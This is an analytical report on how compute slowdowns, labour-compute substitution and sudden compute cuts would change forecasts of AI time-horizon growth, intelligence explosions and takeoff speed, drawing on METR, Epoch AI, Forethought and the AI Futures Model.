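The cause of a slowdown therefore matters as well as its size. If investors lose interest, developers will probably buy fewer chips and hire fewer people, and Whitfill and colleagues point out that the proportional rule still holds if both slow at the same rate. A power shortage limits compute but not the salary budget, so applying the rule there could exaggerate the delay, even if the rule fitted past data perfectly.

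Developers can also change how they divide their compute. In the version with diminishing returns, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes a tenth of research compute. Suppose total research compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, but the developer keeps training compute growing fourfold by taking chips from experiments. Training's share rises from 10% to 20% in the first year and 40% in the second. With the estimated constants, and if algorithms adjust immediately, horizon growth would fall by 28% in the first year and 34% in the second, instead of the 50% expected with a fixed split. The developer could therefore postpone much of the slowdown for two years, but in the third year training would take 80% of the total and experiment compute would shrink, which would slow algorithmic progress.

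### OpenAI's plans in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI reportedly told investors it was targeting about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. By July the projection had risen to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A company presentation from the same month listed about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure, 43% above the February figure. Stan (2026) warns in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that some of the increase may come from including infrastructure in the later figure.

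Horizon growth depends on how fast compute grows, so OpenAI's total spending on compute matters less than how it spreads that spending over the years. If OpenAI spent 43% more every year, its compute would always be 0.16 orders of magnitude higher but would grow no faster. If compute grows fourfold a year, that increase equals about three months of growth.

Growth would be faster if the extra money came mostly in later years. If both totals cover 2026 to 2030 and OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, a figure chosen only for illustration, its spending would have to grow 1.45-fold a year to reach the lower February total and 1.64-fold to reach the higher July total. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, compute would grow 2.05-fold a year under the February plan and 2.33-fold under the July one. Under the proportional rule, horizon growth would be about 52% and 61% of the growth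 that goes with fourfold compute growth, so the larger budget would recover only part of the lost growth.

Even under the July plan, OpenAI's spending growth would slow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending has been tripling every year. If that continued from 2026 to 2030, the five-year total would be 121 times the 2026 amount. The plan's total of $856 billion would then leave only $7 billion for 2026, less than Anthropic spent in the third quarter of that year alone.

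The plans also depend on money OpenAI doesn't yet have. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, the company forecasts cumulative revenue of $840 billion, which is less than the planned spending on compute and infrastructure alone. OpenAI expects revenue to grow from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. In Yang's (2026) Chinese-language *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*, the Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler estimates that OpenAI's disclosed compute contracts come to $614 billion by 2030, assuming the data centres open on time and nobody cancels a project.

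These totals include spending on running models for customers, so they don't measure research compute directly. If the share spent on serving customers grows, research compute will grow more slowly than the total budget. A modeller who updated the original forecast with the $856 billion figure alone could therefore overestimate the compute available for training and experiments.

### Faster growth in the time horizon

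Since 2024, the time horizon has doubled faster than once every seven months, the rate that Whitfill and colleagues took from the longer trend. METR (2026) estimated in January that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024 on its new set of tasks and every 109 days on its old one, both under four months.

Under the proportional rule, that acceleration should have required much faster growth in compute. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 109 days nearly doubles the growth rate. If compute was growing fourfold a year before, it would have to grow about 15-fold a year to explain the change, or 28-fold for a doubling time of 89 days. But OpenAI's threefold growth in spending, combined with more computing power per dollar, implies only about fourfold growth in compute. Either the multiplier has risen or the measured time horizon has grown faster than the capability it is supposed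 to represent. A one-time improvement in training methods could raise the multiplier for a few years without changing how the horizon responds to compute in the long run.

Some of the change comes from measurement. When METR replaced tasks, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These revisions made the trend steeper, though the models were the same. Better estimates of human completion times affect the slope less. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), none of the reanalyses changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Consistent errors in human times could still make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size would move the forecast date of a milestone by about five months.

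Equal steps on the logarithmic scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI models passed through the easy range during the years covered by the historical trend, so some of the steady growth that Whitfill and colleagues relied on may reflect the choice of scale. A power law fitted across that range could predict longer horizons too optimistically.

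Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) disputes that benchmark trends describe ordinary work. It argues that the length of real tasks AI completed at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. Four months is a short period, and the tasks employees give to AI can change as they learn what it does well. Even so, a forecaster predicting the automation of real research shouldn't assume that it grows at the same rate as benchmark performance. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

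If the faster trend is real and lasts until compute growth slows, the slowdown will delay milestones by less. Suppose that in January 2026 AI has a horizon of five hours at one success rate and one hour at a stricter rate. The milestone is a one-month horizon, or 167 hours. From January 2028, the slowdown cuts horizon growth to a third of its earlier rate.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Date without slowdown | Delay |
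|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 7 months | December 2028 | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 7 months | April 2030 | 4.6 years |
| 5 hours | 4 months | September 2027 | None |
| 1 hour | 4 months | June 2028 | 11 months |

The compute slowdown is the same in every row. A forecaster who updates the compute projection but keeps the old horizon trend will overestimate the delay, and one who extends the recent trend indefinitely may miss the delay.

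### Faster progress at Anthropic

Evidence from one company allows a closer look at the proportional rule. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved on a broad benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration.

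Faster growth in experiment compute could still have caused the acceleration. Suppose scores on the index rise linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, training compute continues to grow fourfold a year and λ/β is 0.95. Experiment compute would then have to grow about 50-fold a year, up from fourfold, to make progress 1.9 times as fast on its own. Anthropic's total compute spending was growing only fourfold a year. Chips with more computing power per dollar and a larger share for experiments would make experiment compute grow faster than spending, but 50-fold growth for a year would be hard to achieve.

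The size of the acceleration is much less certain than this calculation suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. At 1.4, experiment compute would need to grow about 12-fold a year. At 1.1, it would need to grow only about fivefold, which fourfold growth in spending and the usual improvement in chips could together provide. Outsiders can't easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

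METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli puts the figure below 50%, arguing that METR's estimate leaves out the effect of the extra compute a company has reason to buy when AI makes its researchers more productive. If AI doubled effective research labour and Anthropic doubled experiment compute to match, Greenblatt's rule would make progress twice as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 1.46 times as fast, and the extra compute alone 1.37 times.

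These shares don't show what would happen if one input were missing. If a regulator prevented Anthropic from buying the extra compute, the rule predicts that AI assistance would still make progress 1.46 times as fast. If Anthropic lost the AI assistance but still bought the extra compute, progress would be 1.37 times as fast. But if it had bought the compute only because AI helped its researchers use it, losing the assistance would remove the whole acceleration.

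## Can more research labour make up for scarce compute?

By Greenblatt's rule, Anthropic's progress became 1.46 times as fast when AI doubled the company's research labour. Each further doubling multiplies the speed by 1.46 again, even if compute never grows. If the rule holds, AI that does most of the research could keep software improving quickly through a compute shortage, and removing the shortage would hardly move the forecast date. But if researchers need more experiments to make use of more ideas, extra labour will soon stop helping, and the compute limit will matter almost as much as it would without the extra labour.

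### The production function

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, meaning the pace of software progress. K is the compute available for experiments, and L is human and AI research labour. All three equal 1 today. The weight a is the elasticity of output with respect to compute at today's levels, and 1 − a is the elasticity with respect to labour. The exponent r determines how well one input can replace the other. Many papers report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), instead of r.

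As r approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = K^a × L^(1−a), known as Cobb-Douglas. Greenblatt's rule has this form with a = 0.45, so each 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.55%, however scarce compute is. As r falls towards minus infinity, Y approaches the smaller of K and L, so the scarcer input alone limits output, as oven time did for the baker.

If r is negative, adding labour alone can raise Y only up to a limit. As L grows without limit, L^r approaches zero and Y approaches a^(1/r) × K.

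Suppose the weights are equal (a = 0.5), compute stays fixed at 1 and labour rises 100-fold. If r is −0.15, L^r is about 0.50. The average of that and compute's 1 is 0.75, and raising 0.75 to the power of −1/0.15 gives 6.8.

| r | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Output with 100 times the labour and compute | Gain from the extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | None | 100 | 10-fold |
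| −0.15 | 6.8 | About 100 | 100 | 15-fold |
| −2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 100 | 71-fold |

If removing the compute limit lets compute rise 100-fold too, output reaches 100 in every case. Extra compute therefore speeds up research even under Cobb-Douglas, but the speed-up is seven times as large at r = −2.

The effect on the date can be much smaller. In the invented forecast, power and chip shortages begin in January 2030, with 2 orders of magnitude still to go, and delay the milestone by 16 months. Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 100 then, and software growth rises in proportion to research output. If r is 0, software growth jumps from 0.4 orders of magnitude a year to 4.0, and the delay formula gives a delay of about two weeks. If r is −0.15, growth rises to 2.7 and the delay is about one month. If r is −2, growth rises to 0.57 and the delay is about 11 months. These delays include only the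 effect of lost training compute. If the shortages also limit experiments, the delays are longer, especially at r = −2, where output is almost proportional to compute.

### What AI companies' spending implies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If a company minimises its costs, each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise its compute per researcher by σ%. Whitfill and Wu measured this response using 27 annual observations from 2014 to 2024, assuming that AI itself did no research in those years.

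They found σ = 2.58, which corresponds to r = 0.61. At that value, labour substitutes for compute well enough that adding labour would keep raising output without a ceiling. With equal weights, a 100-fold rise in labour would raise output 35-fold.

The alternative version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case in which the scarcest input alone determines output.

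The two versions give different results because the same spending can be interpreted in two ways. Companies had been spending a growing share of their research budgets on compute. Since a unit of compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, this looks like a switch to the cheaper input. But experiments near the size of the largest models were getting more expensive, so the growing share also looks like companies paying more for something they couldn't replace.

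The data on research compute are weak. Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. If the true ratio is different but constant, the results are unaffected, but if it changed over the decade, both could be distorted. The fixed ratio also makes training compute in their data exactly three times research compute, and the experiments version uses training compute to help explain research compute per employee. This overlap helps explain why the version fits so closely (R² = 0.98). Whitfill and Wu warn that its estimate "could be badly wrong".

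The result for raw compute is sensitive to how compute is priced. Better algorithms lower its effective price, and when Whitfill and Wu adjusted for this, σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 means that adding labour alone can raise output only up to a ceiling. The approximate 95% interval runs from 0.69 to 1.09. With equal weights on labour and compute, the low end implies a ceiling of about five times today's output, and the high end implies no ceiling.

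### The values that modellers choose

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Thomas Kwa, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Model uses a median r of −0.15 for labour and compute, with a plausible range that includes zero. Kwa's own model uses Cobb-Douglas, which he says Lifland rejected because it lets a fixed number of researchers make unlimited progress if compute is unlimited.

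Kwa doesn't find that so implausible. He thinks developers with infinite compute could build superintelligence within weeks, and could then, within months, develop algorithms that would take humans billions of years with today's compute. He also argues that the choice makes little difference, because the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he forecasts. With equal weights on labour and compute, that is true for a tenfold rise in labour, which raises output 3.2-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 2.9-fold at r = −0.15. A hundredfold rise increases output 10-fold and 6.8-fold respectively, a gap that could matter in forecasts where AI takes over research quickly.

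The weights may matter more than r. Kwa gives labour 12% to 35% of the combined weight, compared with 55% in Greenblatt's rule and 67% in the appendix on OpenAI's compute slowdown. Under Cobb-Douglas with weights that sum to 1, a 100-fold rise in labour would raise output 1.7-fold if labour's weight is 12% and 22-fold if it is 67%.

Modellers must also decide how much to discount parallel labour, since researchers can duplicate each other's work. The AI Futures Model raises coding labour to a power of about 0.5, so 100 times as many coders count as only ten times as much labour. With equal weights and r = −0.15, output would then rise 2.9-fold instead of 6.8-fold. A removal test that varied only r would miss both of these uncertainties.

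### Whether research can shift to work that needs less compute

Sceptics at Epoch AI argued that labour and compute probably complement each other in AI research, as labour and machinery do elsewhere. They cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate that σ is 0.7 in US manufacturing, which makes r about −0.4. With equal weights, unlimited labour would then speed up progress less than sixfold. Epoch AI concluded that any self-reinforcing growth in software would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. The intuition is that researchers have to test ideas to find out which ones work, and that new ideas need more tests as the easy ones run out.

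Tom Davidson, who built the Full Takeoff Model, disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He argues that a factory is a poor guide to AI research because a washing-machine maker has no equivalent of testing ideas on much smaller models. With abundant labour, AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop failing ones early and work on improvements that need little computation. Only one of these approaches has to succeed for research to get round the shortage.

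Economic studies also tend to find that one input can replace another more easily over longer periods, which the economist Charles Jones attributes to firms inventing new ways to produce. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI could reorganise research in days or weeks, but a new way of working might still depend on experiments that take months.

Better algorithms could directly ease the compute shortage, because doubling their efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This may not help if only experiments near the size of the largest models count, since those experiments grow along with the models. Davidson answers this objection by arguing that the number of such experiments has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. Whitfill and Wu instead assumed that the number per company had stayed constant. Neither Davidson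 nor Whitfill and Wu measured the number directly.

The size of experiments matters if algorithms that help large models do little for small ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has mostly favoured large training runs. As an extreme example, they consider a model in which capability is

min(A, T) × T

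where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute grows. Automating research would then leave the compute limit fully in force, even if researchers needed no compute for their experiments.

But researchers may have developed algorithms for large runs because runs were growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this response directed technical change. In that case, estimates based on past progress of how much future progress depends on compute would be too high.

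Davidson thinks r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He reached this range partly by judging that a maximum speed below ten times today's is implausible, which rules out values below about −0.3 if the weights are equal. Someone who expects a lower maximum speed would choose a lower r, so the estimate amounts to a judgement about what abundant labour could achieve. Davidson bases that judgement on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers.

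Davidson also says that values of r between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. But under the formula, when labour has grown 1,000-fold, output at r = −0.2 is already only a third of what it would be under Cobb-Douglas (r = 0). He estimates a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude in under a year.

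### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

AI researchers run on chips, so if hardware is fixed, their number can grow only as algorithms become more efficient to run. The additional researchers then improve the algorithms further. Whether this loop leads to a software-only singularity depends on r and on how quickly ideas become harder to find.

The conditions Whitfill and Wu derive depend on λ (the effect of extra research effort) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find), as in the time horizon model.

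| Substitution between labour and compute | Condition for explosive growth with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| r below 0 | β below 0 |
| r = 0 | (1 − a) × λ greater than β |
| r above 0 | λ greater than β |

With a negative r, research effort eventually hits a ceiling, so growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, human researchers alone could cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible. A burst of fast progress is still possible even if ideas don't get easier to find. At r = −0.15, the ceiling is about 100 times today's pace, so AI might reach a milestone long before the ceiling slows it.

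*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. Ho and Whitfill divided the growth of software efficiency by the combined growth of compute and staff. They also guessed that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. Under Cobb-Douglas, this gives labour a third of the weight, so the figure to compare with 1 is about 0.32. Their other estimates of λ/β, some above 1, also fall below 1 after the same adjustment.

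Cunningham and colleagues test a less extreme possibility, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This occurs if AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay constant. The strength of the feedback loop is a product of three responses, and has to exceed 1:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort rises
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
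- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which implies that 1% more research effort improves algorithmic efficiency by 1%. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the index by 0.065 points. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

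They had almost no direct evidence on that figure, so they made a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies had not shown that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of 0.56. A 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to a further 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. AI would amplify progress, but growth would still depend on outside inputs.

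The staff's figure is probably too high, and a given speedup in engineering raises research effort by less because research also needs compute. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their conclusion also depends on how fast algorithms improve. They cite another estimate that efficiency has been rising tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. Using that figure and leaving the others unchanged would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

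A loop that passes the test today could fail it later if compute stops growing. With equal weights on labour and compute, a 1% increase in labour now raises research output by 0.5%. If labour rose 100-fold while compute stayed fixed, a further 1% increase in labour would still raise output by 0.5% under Cobb-Douglas, but by only 0.33% at r = −0.15 and by almost nothing at r = −2.

Some models of the loop can't show this weakening. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deliberately leaves out experiment compute to study when AI can replace human thinking, so its model has no experiment limit to remove. The paper notes that such a limit could prevent the explosion it models.

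### Why past data can't settle the question

Different values of r give nearly the same answer until labour has grown much faster than compute. With equal weights and fixed compute, the formula gives these increases in output:

| Increase in labour | r = 0 | r = −0.15 | r = −0.4 | r = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 100-fold | 10 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
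| 10,000-fold | 100 | 23 | 5.3 | 1.4 |

According to Davidson's essay, economic studies often cover settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. Over that range, output at r = −0.15 is within 1% of output under Cobb-Douglas, a difference that errors in the data would easily hide. When labour grows 10,000-fold, the two outputs differ more than fourfold.

AI companies' inputs have changed far more, but mostly in the opposite direction. If compute grows fourfold a year and staff 1.6-fold, compute per researcher rises 2.5-fold a year. A 100-fold increase in labour would return it to its level of about five years earlier. Companies made progress at that level, but their largest models were much smaller. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, each researcher would have fewer of these experiments than ever before, and the companies' earlier progress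 is little guide to what would happen.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that existing estimates of the returns to research mix the effects of better software with those of fast-growing compute. It also warns that the models may fail with extremely large amounts of labour. Past data mostly show the effect of hiring more people, but AI researchers might think faster or have better ideas, and the formula has no separate term for either.

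Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers. They also want to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, although only a few companies have enough compute for the largest runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well. A cheaper option they suggest is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish a 1.41-fold speed-up from a 1.40-fold one.

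A trial that gave some teams 100 times as much AI labour on the same compute would easily distinguish the values, if AI labour were equivalent to adding human researchers. A METR study described by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that it isn't yet. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than returns to human labour did. The agents' results came from a single run. Even if a larger trial found the same pattern, modellers couldn't use it to estimate r without knowing whether the agents had run short of compute or of ideas.

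## What happens to the forecast if compute is suddenly cut tenfold?

If a treaty, war or court order suddenly took away most of an AI developer's chips, its progress would slow, assuming labour can only partly replace compute. In simulations from 2026 with a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut in compute made takeoff about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Takeoff is the period between full automation of coding and superintelligence, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

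The modification changed how the model counts training compute. Without the modification, the same cut could appear much more or much less damaging, depending on how the modeller wrote the cut into the equations.

### Training already done and training still to come

If a developer loses nine-tenths of its chips, the number of training operations it can perform each year (a flow) falls tenfold. The total it has performed so far (a stock) stays intact, because the developer still has the models it has trained.

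Many timeline models multiply a stock of training compute by today's software efficiency to get effective compute. The stock may be all the compute ever used for training or, as in Open Philanthropy's Full Takeoff Model, the compute needed to train one AI. Neither version has a term for the rate of compute use, so a modeller has to decide how the cut changes the stock.

Dividing the stock by ten makes effective compute fall tenfold on the day of the cut, as if the developer had deleted its best model and had to train a replacement on the smaller budget. A real developer could keep improving that model and use it for research.

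Leaving the stock intact but letting it grow more slowly causes the opposite problem. Software efficiency still multiplies the whole stock, so each new algorithm upgrades training runs that finished years ago, without using any more compute. Capability then keeps growing almost as fast as software improves, even though the developer has few chips left to run new algorithms on.

The modified model avoids both problems by applying software efficiency to compute only as the developer spends it:

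dE/dt = T × S

E is effective compute, T is the flow of training compute and S is software efficiency. A better algorithm makes future training more productive but doesn't change the value of past training.

In the invented forecast, software adds 0.4 orders of magnitude a year and compute adds 0.6. Suppose the developer loses 90% of its compute. Compute then grows at the old rate from the lower level, and software progress continues as before. The table gives the delay in months.

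| Orders of magnitude left at the cut | Stock divided by ten | Stock left intact | Efficiency applied to the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.0 | 5.7 | 10.3 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 11.2 | 12.0 |

Dividing the stock of past training by ten makes the forecast delay too long, while leaving it intact makes the delay too short. The two estimates differ most for near milestones, because past training makes up more of what those milestones require.

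The pattern changes if compute never recovers. With the flow held at a tenth of its former level, a milestone two orders of magnitude away takes 6.5 years to reach if efficiency applies to the flow, 5.2 years if the modeller divides the stock by ten, and 4.5 years if the stock is intact. Dividing the stock reliably exaggerates the immediate loss, but in this case it understates the wait because new algorithms still upgrade whatever remains of the old training.

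### The slowdown factor

The sixfold result compares two simulations. In one, compute and human labour stop growing when AI reaches a chosen milestone. In the other, compute also falls tenfold at that point and stays there. The slowdown factor, N, is how many times longer the second simulation takes to reach a later milestone.

As in the time horizon model, the growth rate of software efficiency is R/S^b, where R is research effort and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research effort is proportional to experiment compute raised to the power z, so a tenfold cut in compute divides research effort by 10^z, or about 4 if z = 0.6.

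The growth rate of effective compute is T × S/E. Immediately after the cut, T is a tenth of its previous value and S and E haven't changed, so effective compute grows a tenth as fast. If software is now growing faster than effective compute, S/E rises and growth recovers. It keeps recovering until the two grow at the same rate:

T × S/E = R/S^b

Rearranging gives S^(1+b) = R × E/T. To compare the simulations at the same capability, take the same E in both. The cut divides R by 10^z and T by 10, which makes S^(1+b) larger by a factor of 10^(1−z). The developer with less compute therefore needs better software to reach the same capability, by a factor of

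10^((1−z)/(1+b)).

Its software grows more slowly for two reasons. Research effort is lower by a factor of 10^z, and ideas are harder to find because the developer has already used up more of the easy ones. Multiplying the two effects gives a reconstruction of the slowdown factor:

N = 10^((b+z)/(1+b))

With b = 1 and z = 0.6, N is 10^0.8, or about 6.3. Research effort falls 4.0-fold, and the developer needs software 1.6 times as efficient, which slows further improvement by another factor of 1.6.

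The formula gives sensible results at the extremes. If b is very large, software hardly improves whatever the developer does, so progress depends on training compute and slows by the full factor of ten. If b is close to zero, ideas don't get harder to find, and progress slows only as much as research effort does.

In the same equations, with b = 1 and z = 0.6, cutting only experiments tenfold would make progress 2.0 times slower, and cutting only training would make it 3.2 times slower. Cutting both multiplies these effects, which gives 6.3 again. If a modeller says only that "compute falls tenfold", the slowdown could therefore be anywhere from twofold to sixfold, depending on which uses are cut.

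### Why the estimate ranges from 3.5 to 8

Most of the uncertainty in the simulations comes from the current rate of software progress. The formula for N doesn't include this rate, but modellers need it to estimate b. If software has improved quickly for a given increase in research effort, ideas can't be getting harder to find very fast.

Suppose experiment compute has grown by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and z is 0.6. Ignoring growth in staff, research effort has then grown by 0.36 orders a year. If software has steadily gained 0.4 orders a year, b is 0.36/0.4 = 0.9 and N is 6.2. If software has gained a full order a year, b is 0.36 and N is 5.1. So faster software progress before the cut implies a smaller slowdown after it.

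The other main source of uncertainty is how strongly software progress responds to experiment compute. The AI Futures Model's estimate of this response comes from a poll of AI researchers. With b = 1, lowering z from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces N to 5.0, and raising it to 0.8 increases N to 7.9.

The timing of the cut matters less. With the model's parameters at their median values, N ranges from 5.2 to about 6 depending on how capable AI is when the cut comes. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown is about five.

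An early cut slows research less because humans still do the work, and losing compute doesn't reduce their number. Suppose research effort is proportional to the square root of experiment compute times the square root of effective labour. A tenfold loss of compute then reduces effort 3.2-fold if humans do the research. If AI does it, the cut also removes nine-tenths of the researchers. The total reduction is then 5.6-fold if effective labour is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers working in parallel, as the AI Futures Model assumes for coders. In that model, experiments limit progress so much during takeoff that losing AI researchers matters less than this example implies.

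If the slowdown factor is roughly constant, the delay grows with the time takeoff would still need with compute frozen. A sixfold slowdown adds ten years if takeoff would need another two years, but 15 months if it would need only three more months.

### What the equations leave out

The modified model treats AI development as one continuous training run. Real developers sometimes start from scratch, for example to use a new architecture, and would then have to rebuild effective compute on a tenth of the budget. The simulations don't include such restarts, so a real cut would probably cause a somewhat larger slowdown.

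The formula for N also leaves out the recovery after the cut, when progress is slowest. In the invented forecast, if compute stays at a tenth of its former level, effective compute at first grows by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. Growth takes 14 months to reach 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, half its eventual rate. For a milestone that is near when the cut comes, the slowdown could be closer to tenfold than sixfold.

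Another simplification is that each percentage cut in experiment compute has the same proportional effect, however much has already been cut. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tests the hypothesis that key algorithmic advances depend on compute. Its researchers added several advances to a version of the language model GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, a ninth as many as the original. They measured how much extra compute would be needed to reach the same loss without each advance. An advance worth a lot in large models but little in small ones would be hard to discover after a tenfold cut. If the most valuable advances are of this kind, z would be higher for a large cut than for a small one, and the slowdown would be greater.

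How a cut affects experiments may also depend on whether training runs shrink too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* considers it unclear whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If they do, cutting compute equally for both could leave the number of useful experiments unchanged, and research might slow less than the formula predicts. But a developer that kept building on the large models it trained before the cut would still need large experiments, and could run only a tenth as many.

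### Adding compute instead

A modeller can make the same change in reverse when removing a constraint. If they represent the sudden end of a chip shortage by multiplying the stock of training compute by ten, capability jumps by an order of magnitude before the new chips have done any work. Increasing the flow of new compute instead avoids the jump.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* applies the reverse calculation to a proposal by the AI Futures Project. Under the proposal, the US and China would pause software progress around 2030 while continuing to build up compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, about five times as fast. Compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal collapsed, the explosion would be 25 times as fast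 in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would have lasted a year without the build-up would last about two weeks in 2033 and a day or less in 2040.

These figures apply the same fivefold gain to each of four successive tenfold increases, so small errors compound. A gain of six instead of five would turn the 600-fold speed-up into about 1,300-fold. The calculation also assumes that no experiment or training run has a minimum duration, which is much less plausible for an explosion lasting a day than for one lasting several months.

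Forethought points out that if a shortage of compute was preventing an intelligence explosion, the extra compute could also cause one. A slowdown or speed-up factor can't represent that, because there is no original duration to multiply.

### Writing the cut down

The effect of a tenfold cut on the length of takeoff also depends on whether compute keeps growing afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, while compute doubles every six months. In this model, the pace of research is proportional to research compute raised to a power. With a power of 1/2, which Gan uses as an example, a tenfold cut makes research 3.2 times slower at any given moment.

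| Compute during takeoff | Length without the cut | Length with the cut | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | 18 months | 33 months | 1.8-fold |
| Stays constant | 32 months | 100 months | 3.2-fold |

When compute keeps doubling, the developer regains its original level after 20 months, so most of the loss is temporary. Comparing the 100-month takeoff with the 18-month one gives a 5.6-fold slowdown, but this combines the effect of the cut with the effect of ending compute growth. The sixfold result from the AI Futures Model isolates the cut because compute is constant in both simulations. Multiplying the 18-month takeoff by six to get nine years would be wrong, because the 18 months already include the benefit of growing compute.

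A one-off cut in compute, followed by normal growth, delays every distant milestone by a similar amount. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* instead considers a lasting fall in compute growth, which delays some milestones more than others.

The developer's response matters too. The simulations assume that it makes equal percentage cuts to final training runs, experiments and AI researchers. In the simplified equations behind N, this is also the best long-run response if the developer was dividing its compute well before the cut. The long-run pace of progress is then proportional to

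(experiment compute)^(z/(1+b)) × (training compute)^(b/(1+b)),

and the best ratio of experiments to training is z to b, however much compute there is.

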